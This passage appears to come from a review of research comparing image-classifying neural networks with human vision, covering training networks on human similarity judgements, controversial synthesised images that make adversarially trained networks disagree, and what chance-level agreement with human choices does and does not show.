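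Yu and colleagues' finding that agreement rises with accuracy also seems to contradict Mahner and colleagues, who found almost no relation between universality and accuracy. The difference may come from what each network was compared with. Yu and colleagues measured how well each network matched the most accurate one, a ConvNeXt, and most of their analysis used ConvNeXt networks. Agreement was much higher within an architecture family than between families, so an accurate ConvNeXt can easily resemble the best ConvNeXt without resembling image networks in general. Mahner and colleagues compared each network with 161 others of many kinds.

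The brain result is harder to reconcile with the decline Linsley, Feng and Serre found in how well the most accurate networks predict monkeys' neurons. The two results come from different species, recordings and networks, and a collection drawn largely from one family of networks may not show a trend that appears across a decade of designs.

### Training networks on human similarity judgements

All of these results are correlations across existing networks. A stronger test is to make a network more like people and see whether it also becomes more like other networks.

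In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues developed a way to do the first part. The main obstacle is that human judgements are expensive, and the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of pictures. So they trained one network to imitate people and used it to produce as many judgements as they needed. The details and figures here come from their 2024 preprint.

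They started with a pretrained image-text network, the teacher, and learned a linear transformation of its representation that best reproduced people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS. A penalty kept the transformation near a plain rescaling, so images that were close together would mostly stay close. The teacher then agreed with people on 61.7% of the choices, close to the noise ceiling.

Next, they ran ImageNet pictures through the teacher and grouped the results into broad clusters. They drew sets of three pictures, two from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's judgement of which two were most similar. Finally, they trained other networks, the students, to reproduce these judgements, with a second penalty that kept the students' weights near their original values. The students learned to match the probability the teacher gave each answer, so if the teacher gave a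 70% chance that a cat and a dog were the most similar pair, the student learned to give 70% too. This matters because people are also unsure about many of these choices.

Before this training, the networks matched between 34.9% and 51.2% of people's choices, and afterwards they matched between 60.5% and 62.5%. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is the noise ceiling, the weakest network, an ordinary classifier, rose from 5% to 81%.

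Much of that gain is unsurprising, since the teacher had learned from the same collection of human choices. Tests on other collections, where people had arranged pictures on a screen or rated pairs for similarity, are better evidence. The correlation with human similarity judgments rose from 0.05–0.51 to 0.66–0.76 on pictures of many different things, and from 0.22–0.48 to 0.50–0.56 on pictures of a single kind of thing. The improvement was larger for broad distinctions, which fits the team's diagnosis that networks handle details such as texture and colour fairly well but arrange distant concepts less systematically. The trained networks also did better on various other visual tasks and on pictures unlike their training data.

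Mahner and colleagues then compared nine networks that had gone through this training with their original versions. Universality rose in eight of the nine, from an average of 0.203 to 0.258. After the training, the networks' dimensions also predicted 57.9% of human choices, up from 48.0%, and predicted the responses of monkeys' neurons more accurately.

Training networks towards human judgements made them more like other networks, most of which had not been trained on such judgements. This is the most direct evidence that the dimensions networks share are related to the ones people use. But the average gain in similarity was small and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.011 to 0.100.

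All nine students also learned from an image-text network, so some of the gain might have come from copying the teacher and not from the human judgements behind it. Teaching the same students with the version of the teacher that hadn't yet learned from people would separate the two explanations. The experiment also doesn't show whether making a network more like other networks would make it more like people, which Mahner and colleagues leave as an open question.

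### Synthesising images that make networks disagree

Ordinary photographs are a weak test of whether two observers categorize images by the same rules, because two networks can agree on almost every photograph while using different rules. To tell such networks apart, researchers can search for images on which the networks disagree, then ask people to classify those images. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced such images in 2020 and called them controversial stimuli.

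They worked with handwritten digits and small colour pictures, changing the pixels directly until two networks confidently gave different labels. When they set an ordinary network against an adversarially trained one, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. When both networks were adversarially trained, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images. Networks that had also learned what the pictures in each category look like predicted people's answers better than networks trained only to choose the right label. This fits the later finding by Chang Ortega and colleagues that networks trained on mixed objectives matched people best.

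Unrecognisable images show that a network can be confident about nonsense, but they don't show much about where its boundary between two categories lies. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore made controversial images that looked more like objects. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). These were among the most resistant to adversarial attacks that change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range, or about 1.6%.

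For each image, the researchers chose two networks and gave each a different target, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. They then searched for an image $x$ that made both networks confident, by minimising

$$-\log f_1(\text{lion}\mid x)-\log f_2(\text{race car}\mid x)$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the probabilities that the two networks give to their targets. The search didn't change pixels directly. It adjusted 130 numbers that controlled BigGAN, a program trained to generate pictures like those in ImageNet. At each step, it tried 22 versions and moved towards the better ones. This kept the results close to recognisable objects, although many looked strange. With eight categories, six pairs of networks and three images for each combination, the researchers produced 1,008 images. Sixty people each saw 168 of them and chose between the two target labels, so that ten people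 judged every image.

The researchers measured how often each network's preference between the two labels matched a person's choice.

| Images | Networks | Matched people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Made to split this network from another | The four used in the search | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Made to split two of the other networks | The same four | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| All 1,008 | 17 other adversarially trained networks | 60.7% to 73.2% |

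People largely agreed with one another. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted a participant's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time on the images in the first row, and 85.9% of the time across all images.

### What chance agreement means here

The four reported figures of about 50% average 50%, as they would have whatever people had chosen, so their average is not evidence of complete failure. For each image, one network's label was "lion", the other's was "race car", and the participant had to choose one of the two. Each choice therefore matched exactly one of the two networks.

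No network did much better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, that network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers. None of the four came close to this with real people. But four networks that were all quite similar to people, each with a few faults of its own, would also score about 50% each, because the search would find those faults. The result therefore shows that each network has confident errors that a search can find, but not how common those errors are.

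The same caution applies to the breakdown by difficulty. On images that all ten people classified the same way, the networks matched them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, but the average on this subset was also bound to be 50%. On each of these images, one of the two networks disagreed with all ten people, so unclear images can't fully explain the networks' disagreement with people.

The 17 other networks provide a better measure of the general gap because the researchers didn't use them to make the images. On average, they matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks were a little over halfway between guessing and matching a person as often as another person would. Networks that resisted attacks better, had more weights or were more accurate on ordinary pictures did not match people significantly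 better.

Pairs of these 17 networks agreed 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the networks agreed with people. In many of the earlier comparisons, networks shared errors that people did not make, but here the networks' responses had no shared pattern that set them apart from people's. This may be partly because the researchers had selected images on which adversarially trained networks disagree, which would lower the agreement among other networks of that kind.

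The comparison between networks and people also isn't quite even, because nobody searched for images that would fool a particular participant. Reznik and colleagues note that each person's vision might have its own faults, which such a search would reveal. A fair counterpart to the first row of the table would be a person targeted by such a search. The comparison with the 17 networks avoids this problem, since neither they nor the participants were targets, but it covers only eight categories and one kind of robustness.

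### Agreement on photographs and failure on synthesised images

Networks that do well on ordinary photographs can fail on images like these because a test on photographs measures average agreement over pictures that people happened to take, while a search is meant to find the exceptions to that agreement.

In the invented dog example, agreement between the network and people depends heavily on how the images are chosen. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 dog photographs show both the fur that the network relies on and the head that people rely on, and that the dogs in the other ten have clipped coats. The network agrees with people on 99% of the photographs. A program that searched for disagreement would produce images of clipped dogs or furry cushions, and agreement on those would be 0%. Both figures would be accurate, but neither could be used to predict the other.

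Adversarial training does little to close this gap because it controls a network's answers only close to the training pictures. The line between "lion" and "race car" passes through images that are nothing like any photograph, so the training has little influence on whether the network puts the line where people do. Adversarially trained networks can therefore have more human-like importance maps, as Linsley and his co-authors found, and still sort these images differently from people.

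The split between shared and private dimensions may explain why the search succeeds so easily. A network's class scores depend on its whole representation, including dimensions that few other networks have. A search aimed at one network can alter an image along those private dimensions until the network's label changes, while barely affecting the shared ones. Other networks and people, who lack the private dimensions, would be unlikely to change their answers. Neither Mahner's team nor Reznik's tested this directly.

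Reznik and colleagues cite similar evidence from an earlier experiment by Feather and others (2023) on metamers, which are synthesised images that a network represents in the same way as a natural one. How well people recognised one network's metamers correlated closely with how well other networks recognised them. Both people and the other networks failed to recognise images that depended on one network's peculiarities.

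However, private dimensions can't explain the whole gap. The 17 networks that no one had targeted still matched people much less often than people matched one another, so what those networks share is not enough to make them sort such images as people do.
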